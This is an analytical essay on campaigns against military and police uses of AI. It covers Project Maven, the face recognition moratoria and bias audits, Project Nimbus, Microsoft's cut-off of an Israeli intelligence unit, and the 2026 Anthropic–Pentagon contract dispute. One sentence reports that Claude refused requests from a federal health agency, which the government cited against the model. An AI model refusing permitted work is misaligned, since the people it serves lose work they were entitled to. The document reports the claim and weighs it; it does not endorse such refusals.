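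There is less evidence that the protest helped the wider industry. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) identified at least 21 software and AI companies that worked on the Maven Smart System. Nearly a quarter were less than ten years old, and just under half had fewer than 500 employees. The group is young for defence contractors, but it also includes Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Raytheon, and Cukor had been recruiting startups before anyone at Google objected. The protest by Google's staff gave Palantir an opening, but most of Palantir's growth on Maven came after 2022, when the war in Ukraine had given the army a reason to want the system.

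## Face recognition for the police

Google acted alone when it left Project Maven, and other suppliers took over its work. In June 2020, by contrast, three large companies pulled back from selling face recognition to American police within four days. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Two days later Amazon barred the police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

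Police mostly use face recognition to identify someone in a photograph, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for known faces in a database, and returns the closest matches. If the closest match is only a lookalike, investigators may treat an innocent person as a suspect.

### Two years of pressure on Amazon

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition to the police. A coalition of 70 organisations, some shareholders and hundreds of thousands of petition signers asked Amazon to stop. In June, the month Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos. According to Privacy SOS, they asked him to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement and to be more open about contracts with police departments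 and with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Amazon kept selling it to the police. An anonymous employee later said that about 450 people had signed the letter, compared with more than 4,000 at Google.

One customer, the Orlando police, did let its contract with Amazon lapse that June, as Detrick (2018) reported in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition*. The department was one of two in an Amazon pilot programme. It later tried the software again and gave up in 2019 after technical problems.

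In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested how accurately facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, guessed people's sex from photographs. The photographs showed members of parliament from African and European countries. All three programs were about 99 percent accurate on lighter-skinned men. On darker-skinned women, Microsoft's program was wrong 20.8 percent of the time and the other two about 35 percent, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

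Buolamwini and Deborah Raji then tested Amazon's Rekognition software and found that it got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 31 percent of the time. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching faces, which is what the police use the software for. The tasks do differ, which limits what the audits can show about wrongful arrests. But the ACLU had also tested matching, and Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mug shots. In April 2019 a group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

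Amazon still didn't change its policy. In February 2020 Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud business, defended police use of Rekognition, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

### Why the companies acted in June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the country. Amazon announced its moratorium 16 days after the killing. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that the company did not say why it was acting then, but the timing leaves little doubt that the protests prompted it. Staff and researchers had been asking for the same thing for up to two years without success.

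The protests don't explain why the companies chose face recognition, though, since police buy many other products from technology companies. The audits probably do, because by 2020 they had made face recognition a well-known example of racial bias in software. IBM's letter, reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, called for testing AI systems for bias, particularly those used in law enforcement. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* also credits Buolamwini and Raji's research, along with years of pressure from campaigners and investors. Access Now is itself a campaign group, so it has an interest in saying this, but the order of events supports its account.

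In 2019, a year before the protests, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a police agency in California because it expected the software to misidentify women and minorities more often.

The companies also expected a law, and a company that expects new rules within months gives up little by pausing until they arrive. Amazon wrote in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped a year would give Congress enough time to write rules. House Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of the technology and banned it on body cameras, according to Michigan Public (2020).

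Congress never passed the bill. Amazon extended its pause until further notice in May 2021, even though a federal law did not look close, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. An expected law may help explain the first year of the pause, but continued pressure better explains the years since. AP's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* described technology companies as under pressure from civil rights activists and their own workers, though Amazon again gave no reason.

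All three companies gave up little. Microsoft had no US police customers for face recognition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new* (2020). IBM continued to support its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon did have police customers, including a sheriff's office in Oregon that searched its old mug shots with Rekognition. Some campaigners still called Amazon's one-year pause a "public relations stunt", as Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*. That criticism seemed fair at the time, but it is harder to defend now that Amazon has kept the pause for six years.

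### What the limits cover now

Amazon announced a moratorium on "police use" of its face recognition technology. The moratorium was still in its contract terms in May 2026, but in a narrower form than most people would have understood from the announcement. The terms published by AWS, its cloud business, bar police departments only from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and allow them to use it to find missing persons.

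Amazon denies that it has relaxed the rule. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found that they did not mention the moratorium on 24 June 2020, two weeks after Amazon announced it. By 26 June the terms included it, but only for criminal investigations. Amazon is therefore right that it did not weaken the contract later, but the moratorium it first wrote into the contract was weaker than the one it had announced.

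It has never been clear whether the moratorium covers federal agencies. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The FBI planned to customise the software to find weapons, explosives and nudity in images and video, none of which requires face comparison. The bureau had been trying Rekognition since early 2018, after agents spent three weeks working around the clock to review footage of a mass shooting in Las Vegas. Amazon said that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation, and the FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly which features it could use.

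Some agencies may be exempt. Another clause in the contract requires law enforcement agencies that use Rekognition for criminal investigations to publish a description of how they use face recognition, and gives an FBI statement as an example. This requirement would be odd if no such agency could use the face features. The clause may be left over from before the moratorium, but Amazon could clarify this by saying whether the FBI counts as a police department.

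Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition's face recognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon executives say they have kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

IBM gave up its general-purpose face recognition product in 2020 but continued some work on the technology. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £54.7 million to build the British government a biometrics system that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance. That fits the wording of its 2020 letter, but people who had read that IBM was leaving face recognition would not have expected the contract.

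Microsoft tightened its rules in 2024 by barring US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. It had already promised not to sell face recognition to police until Congress passed a national law. Congress still hasn't passed one, so the promise should still apply.

### Who supplied the police instead

American police already bought most of their face recognition from less famous companies, including NEC, Cognitec, Rank One Computing and Clearview AI. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media, so its customers could search for people who had never been arrested. In January 2020, five months before the moratoria, Clearview said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service in the previous year.

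Since these rivals were already ahead, the three companies probably did not delay police face recognition in general. Smith said at the time that if responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to take a stand", that would not protect Black Americans, and that Congress had to act (reported in Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*). He had a commercial interest in rules that would also bind his competitors, but he was right about what would happen without them.

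Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 campaigns against AI systems and found that the outcome depended partly on whether the institution under pressure had alternatives. A police department has a very easy alternative if it can switch to another supplier.

Nobody publishes a full count of police searches, but their use appears to be growing. Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Federal immigration officers at ICE and Customs and Border Protection now use a face recognition app on their phones, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that ICE doesn't let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. In Britain, civil liberties groups were trying in August 2026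 to stop Nottinghamshire's police from introducing live face recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

### What the law now forbids

American rules on police use of face recognition vary by city and state. In May 2019, a year before the companies acted, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using the technology. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Maine passed a strict state law in 2021. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their restrictions in 2022.

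Congress has considered a national moratorium several times. Democrats introduced one such bill on 25 June 2020, two weeks after Amazon's announcement (Common Dreams, *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition*, 2020), and reintroduced it in 2023 and September 2026. The latest version would stop federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed another law to allow it, and would withhold some grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar moratoriums. Unlike a company's refusal, a moratorium would stop an agency from switching suppliers. The latest bill's named sponsors are all Democrats or independents who sit with them, and Republicans controlled Congress when it was introduced.

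The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, except where national law authorises it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is Clearview's method. That ban may be hard to enforce. European regulators had already fined Clearview under older privacy law, but Pi and colleagues note that it did not comply and had no offices or assets in the EU.

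### What the audits did to the products

The refusals changed who could buy some products, while the audits changed how well the products worked. Buolamwini told the three companies her results, and all of them released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions in August 2018 on the same faces, and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

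The table shows how often each program got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong. The later figures for the first three companies are estimates based on the range of improvements that Raji and Buolamwini reported.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 35% | about 17% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | about 4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | about 3% or less |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
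| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is good evidence that public criticism caused the improvement. If the whole industry had been getting better, those two should have improved too, but their error rates were still close to those in the first audit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, and they may have started out even worse. The three named companies also knew which kinds of faces they had failed on, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use.

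Buolamwini also concluded that the companies had been able to build better software all along, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. She reasoned that they could hardly have reduced the problem so fast if its cause had been physical, such as cameras capturing less detail from dark skin.

IBM withdrew its general-purpose face recognition software in 2020, so it sold the improved version for only about two years. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed a person's sex, age and emotions, including the function the auditors had tested.

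Greater accuracy does not answer people who object to the surveillance itself, and it may even help a company sell to the police. Nor does it necessarily reduce the number of mistakes, which depends on how often police use the software:

wrong matches = number of searches × rate of wrong matches

If a better program halves the rate of wrong matches and police run twice as many searches, they will get as many wrong matches as before. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two lawsuits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect face recognition matches.

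## Microsoft, Google and cloud services for the Israeli military

Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition software, does not cover armies. In early 2024 the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's servers to run Rekognition on them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, which summarises a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud.

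Cloud companies rent out storage, computing power and ready-made AI tools. An army can use these for surveillance without anyone at the company building a surveillance product. This makes the work harder for staff to refuse than Project Maven, where engineers could point to a particular piece of software. Even so, Google and Amazon employees have campaigned since 2021 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Microsoft employees began a similar campaign in 2024. Google kept its contract, while Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to one intelligence unit.

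### Project Nimbus

Israel chose Google and Amazon in 2021 for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply its government with cloud services. That October the Guardian published an anonymous letter in which employees asked both companies to pull out. More than 90 people at Google and 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, far fewer than had signed Google's Maven petition.

The war in Gaza increased support for the campaign, No Tech for Apartheid. On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, bringing the total to about 50. The company said all of them had taken part in the disruption, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

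Google publicly defended Nimbus by saying that it served ordinary ministries and was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. But according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*, the contract also covers security services and military units, and forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how these customers use the cloud or suspending their access. The companies also reportedly agreed to warn Israel, through signals hidden in payments, whenever they gave its data to a foreign court or investigator. Both deny evading any legal obligation.

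If these reports are right, Google's staff were asking for something harder than in 2018. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, but it would have to break the Nimbus contract to leave early.

Money alone doesn't explain Google's firmness well. Spread over the contract's first seven years, $1.2 billion is about $170 million a year. Even if Google had received all of it and Amazon nothing, that would have been about 0.05 percent of the 2024 revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which was $350 billion. Google had given up hopes of a larger business when it left Maven. But by 2024 it was trying to win government customers, and a supplier that drops one government under pressure from its staff will worry the others.

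*Google and Amazon* (2026) reports that Google's own lawyers and policy staff had warned that its cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses. It was published by EFF, a digital rights group that wants both companies to investigate how Israel uses their products. EFF concedes that conclusive public evidence of abuse has not emerged for every company involved.

The contract was still in force in late 2026, and its first term runs until 2028. Protesters demonstrated against Amazon over the contract in July 2026, according to the OECD's *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (2026). Inside Google, opposition to military contracts contributed to a union drive at DeepMind. None of this is known to have changed what Google supplies to Israel.

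### The campaign at Microsoft

Microsoft employees named their campaign No Azure for Apartheid, after the company's cloud platform. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two of the campaign's organisers, including the software engineer Hossam Nasr, after they held a vigil at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

Detailed press evidence began to appear three months later, in January 2025, when the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, used leaked documents to describe the engineering support Microsoft had given the Israeli military during the war. In February, the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft's AI had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Internal data also tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications,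 according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). That spring, employees interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary celebration and its Build developer conference, and Microsoft fired several of them.

On 15 May Microsoft (2025) acknowledged employee and public concerns, and said it had interviewed dozens of staff and hired an outside firm for fact-finding. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. Fortune described the statement as apparently Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of how deeply it was involved in the war.

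On 6 August, the Guardian and its partners made the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, on a scale its staff described as "a million calls an hour". The unit had used the recordings to identify bombing targets and to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them after the fact, according to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021.

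| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 August | The Guardian and its partners report the archive of calls |
| Within days | Unit 8200 reportedly moves the recordings off Microsoft's servers |
| 15 August | Microsoft hires the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate |
| 19–20 August | Protesters camp at Microsoft's headquarters |
| 26 August | Protesters occupy the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith |
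| 25 September | Microsoft disables some of the services |

Microsoft dismissed four employees over the August protests, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) gives a figure of a dozen, but that includes employees the police arrested as well as those Microsoft dismissed.

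### What Microsoft cut off

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within the Israeli defence ministry. He did not name the unit, but press reports identified it as Unit 8200. The services included some cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

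Most of the business continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity. Microsoft's final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), says the company still provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation.

The recordings had probably gone by the time Microsoft acted. Datamation reports that Unit 8200 moved them within days of the Guardian's article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The Guardian gave the size of the archive as up to 8,000 terabytes, which sounds like too much to move so quickly. But over a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second, the copying would take about a week:

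8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

Amazon has not confirmed that it received the recordings. The photographs in the November 2026 report don't show whether it did, because the military uploaded them in early 2024, more than a year before it left Azure. They do suggest that a move would have been easy. So does an earlier investigation, described in Data Center Dynamics' *Investigation confirms IDF uses AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Azure*, which found that Israeli military intelligence was already using Amazon's cloud to store surveillance material from Gaza, including billions of audio files.

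Microsoft's decision changed who supplied the unit but probably had little effect on the surveillance. The unit may have lost some time moving its data and replacing Azure's AI tools. A few weeks is a reasonable guess, since it already had a second supplier, but outsiders can't check this. The decision still had value as a precedent. Semafor's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military unit from cloud services* called it extraordinary, given Microsoft's decades of work with the Israeli military.

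### Why Microsoft acted

Microsoft's explanation is that a customer appeared to be breaking its terms of service, which forbid using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. It said it could not have found this out alone because it does not look at customers' data. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on people outside Microsoft who had information the company could not see.

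Nasr sees the cut-off as a victory for the protesters, calling it "validation that direct action works, that escalation works" in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The timing lends his view some support, because Microsoft disabled the services a month after the sit-in at Smith's office.

But Microsoft had opened its second investigation on 15 August, before the encampment and the sit-in. By then it had been dismissing protesters for ten months without announcing any change to what it sold. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that journalism and the legal review that followed it, rather than criticism from staff, caused the decision.

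Staff pressure probably had some effect. Microsoft named its employees' concerns as one reason for its first review, and the managers who read the Guardian's article knew that their staff would read it too. Staff may also have helped to produce the article. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* notes that it relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents. Nobody has publicly established who leaked them, but if the source was an employee, a form of staff protest did contribute, though a very different one from the sit-in.

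The decision depended on the terms of service, but they don't explain its timing, because they had applied all along, including in May, when Microsoft concluded that nobody had broken them. According to IHRB, the first review failed partly because employees in Israel who understood the work did not disclose it. Some had served in Unit 8200. Microsoft had reportedly supplied Israeli military intelligence with 19,000 hours of engineering help during the war, or about ten people working full time for a year. The protesters in Redmond could not stop this work by refusing to do it, because colleagues in Israel were willing to do it.

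European law probably gave Microsoft a strong reason to act quickly. The Netherlands is in the European Union, whose privacy law restricts what companies may do with personal data, and IHRB says the resulting legal risk alarmed Microsoft. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Microsoft had unlawfully processed Palestinians' data. The complaint came too late to have caused the cut-off, but it shows that the risk was real. Smith's memo does not mention European law, but a company would be unlikely to disclose that it feared prosecution.

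The evidence that investors influenced Microsoft is weaker. Microsoft acknowledged hearing from shareholders, and AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* lists them among several sources of pressure. AFSC is a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue. Norway's state investment fund had recently sold some of its shares in Israeli companies, but there is no sign that a large investor threatened to sell its Microsoft shares.

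The Guardian's evidence therefore seems to have been decisive, and hard to ignore because the data was stored in Europe. Staff pressure helped to keep attention on the issue, but Microsoft did not act on it until the article appeared. It is hard to say whether the article would have been enough without the staff campaign.

This also helps explain why Google's staff failed. No newspaper had shown that a particular Israeli unit was using Google's servers in ways that broke Google's rules, and the Nimbus contract reportedly prevents Google from suspending a customer even with such evidence. Israel also required the companies to build data centres in Israel, which makes European regulators less of a threat. Google dismissed more staff than Microsoft did, though it was no harsher towards them in principle.

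### What has changed at Microsoft since

Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, left the company in 2026 along with other senior staff, and Microsoft put its Israeli business under the management of Microsoft France. Its final report also promised five changes:

- stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States;
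- regular reviews of its policies as projects and conflicts change;
- clearer guidance for staff on acceptable uses of its products;
- more ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous reporting channel.

The first and second changes address causes of the failure. A check before signing could stop a project that would be hard to investigate later, and secrecy rules may have kept employees in Israel from telling headquarters what they knew. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the checks have stopped a contract. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the investigators never examined the contents of the military's data and that the report leaves out the departures in Israel.

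Campaigners want Microsoft to do much more. In a letter published in October 2025, several rights groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by Israeli authorities (Human Rights Watch, *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses*, 2025). No Azure for Apartheid disrupted Microsoft's Build conference for a third year in June 2026, according to The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026). Its organisers still want Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military.

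### The HoloLens protest

Microsoft had rejected an earlier demand from its staff outright. In November 2018 the US Army gave it a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, to help soldiers navigate, see in the dark and aim. In February 2019 more than 50 employees signed an open letter asking Microsoft to cancel the contract. They said they had not agreed to develop weapons and that the headset would make war feel like a video game.

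Nadella refused within days, arguing that Microsoft should not withhold technology from elected governments. The company had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other work. In March 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. That was about 45 times the value of the first contract, though the first covered only development and prototypes.

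The headset later had problems unrelated to the letter. In a 2022 field test, soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea, mostly within three hours of use. Congress refused the $400 million the Army wanted for thousands more headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version. Microsoft improved the design, but the Army remained unsure about buying it in large numbers. In October 2024, Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped making the commercial HoloLens.

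In February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril, a weapons company, would take over the Army programme, and the Army approved the transfer that spring. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who had made his name with the Oculus virtual reality headset, was eager to take on the work. Microsoft no longer makes the headset, as the 2019 signatories had asked, but the change came six years after their request and happened because the product made soldiers ill. Microsoft remained the programme's cloud supplier.

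## The 2026 dispute over military terms for AI models

Microsoft's terms of service forbade mass surveillance, which allowed the company to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit. In early 2026 the US military told AI companies to stop putting such limits in its contracts. Anthropic refused to drop two of them and lost its business with the Pentagon. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted the military's wording, and Google did so despite objections from hundreds of its staff.

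### The contracts and the two limits

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four agreed to build prototypes that would bring their best models into military work, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The usage policy for Claude Gov allowed the military to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. The policy prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

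Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Like Microsoft, it would probably have learned of a breach from a newspaper.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

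Under such a term the customer may do anything the law permits, and in practice the military's own lawyers decide what that is. The law permits a lot in both of the areas Anthropic cared about. American agencies can often buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. A language model could read such records for millions of people and write a profile of each person, which no team of analysts could do. No American statute forbids weapons that pick and attack their own targets. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it.

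Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that AI changes what is possible with surveillance in ways "existing law was not written to address". He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job in which a mistake might kill someone. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, so it was refusing much less than the Google employees who had signed the Maven petition and wanted no part in "warfare technology".

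A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, limits on those two uses would have restricted the military very little. The department objected to a supplier setting them.

### The break in February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

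He said that if the company refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government, to take Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

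Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

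The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The contract was a small loss for Anthropic. It paid at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion that February. The label was much more serious because thousands of Anthropic's potential customers also work for the military. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic made that claim while arguing its case in court, but even a tenth of that amount would exceed the value of the contract.

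### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | Any person |
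| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | The government plans to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government intends to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

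The appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

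The rulings differ in scope. For now, the military and its contractors may not build Claude into the Pentagon's systems. Other federal agencies may use it, and a company that makes aircraft for the military may use Claude in business unrelated to that work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company had received less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organisations do, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major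 cases since 2018.

### How good was the government's case?

The government's best argument is that an army that plans an operation around a piece of software needs to know it will work on the day. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought it could not supply a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses.

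The government could point to some incidents. In 2025 Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and officials took the question as a challenge. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If they did say that, it was a bad offer, because no commander would want to call a software company in the middle of an attack.

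The evidence for sabotage was much weaker. Michael's four-page memo called Anthropic "a hostile party" that might disable Claude during a war. But once the military has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't change it or switch it off, and the government eventually stopped arguing otherwise. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. As for the incidents, the health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

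The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. But any supplier could do that, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was whether the government could trust it.

The two judges in the majority worried more about unpredictability than deliberate sabotage. At the hearing, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with any language model in war, which makes it a poor reason to single out one company. It is also close to Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

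So the Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying from someone else. Lin agreed it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help. But the Pentagon's case for the label was poor, and the government's later behaviour supports that view. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, in some of the more sensitive agencies.

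Critics of "any lawful use" also doubt that the Pentagon's internal rules are much of a safeguard. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, and that officials had filled only three of ten authorised responsible-AI jobs. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Bot Mutiny lists both. The new command suggests that the question about weapons was less hypothetical than the spokesman had implied. It doesn't prove that February's assurance was false, since people may still choose the targets.

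### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

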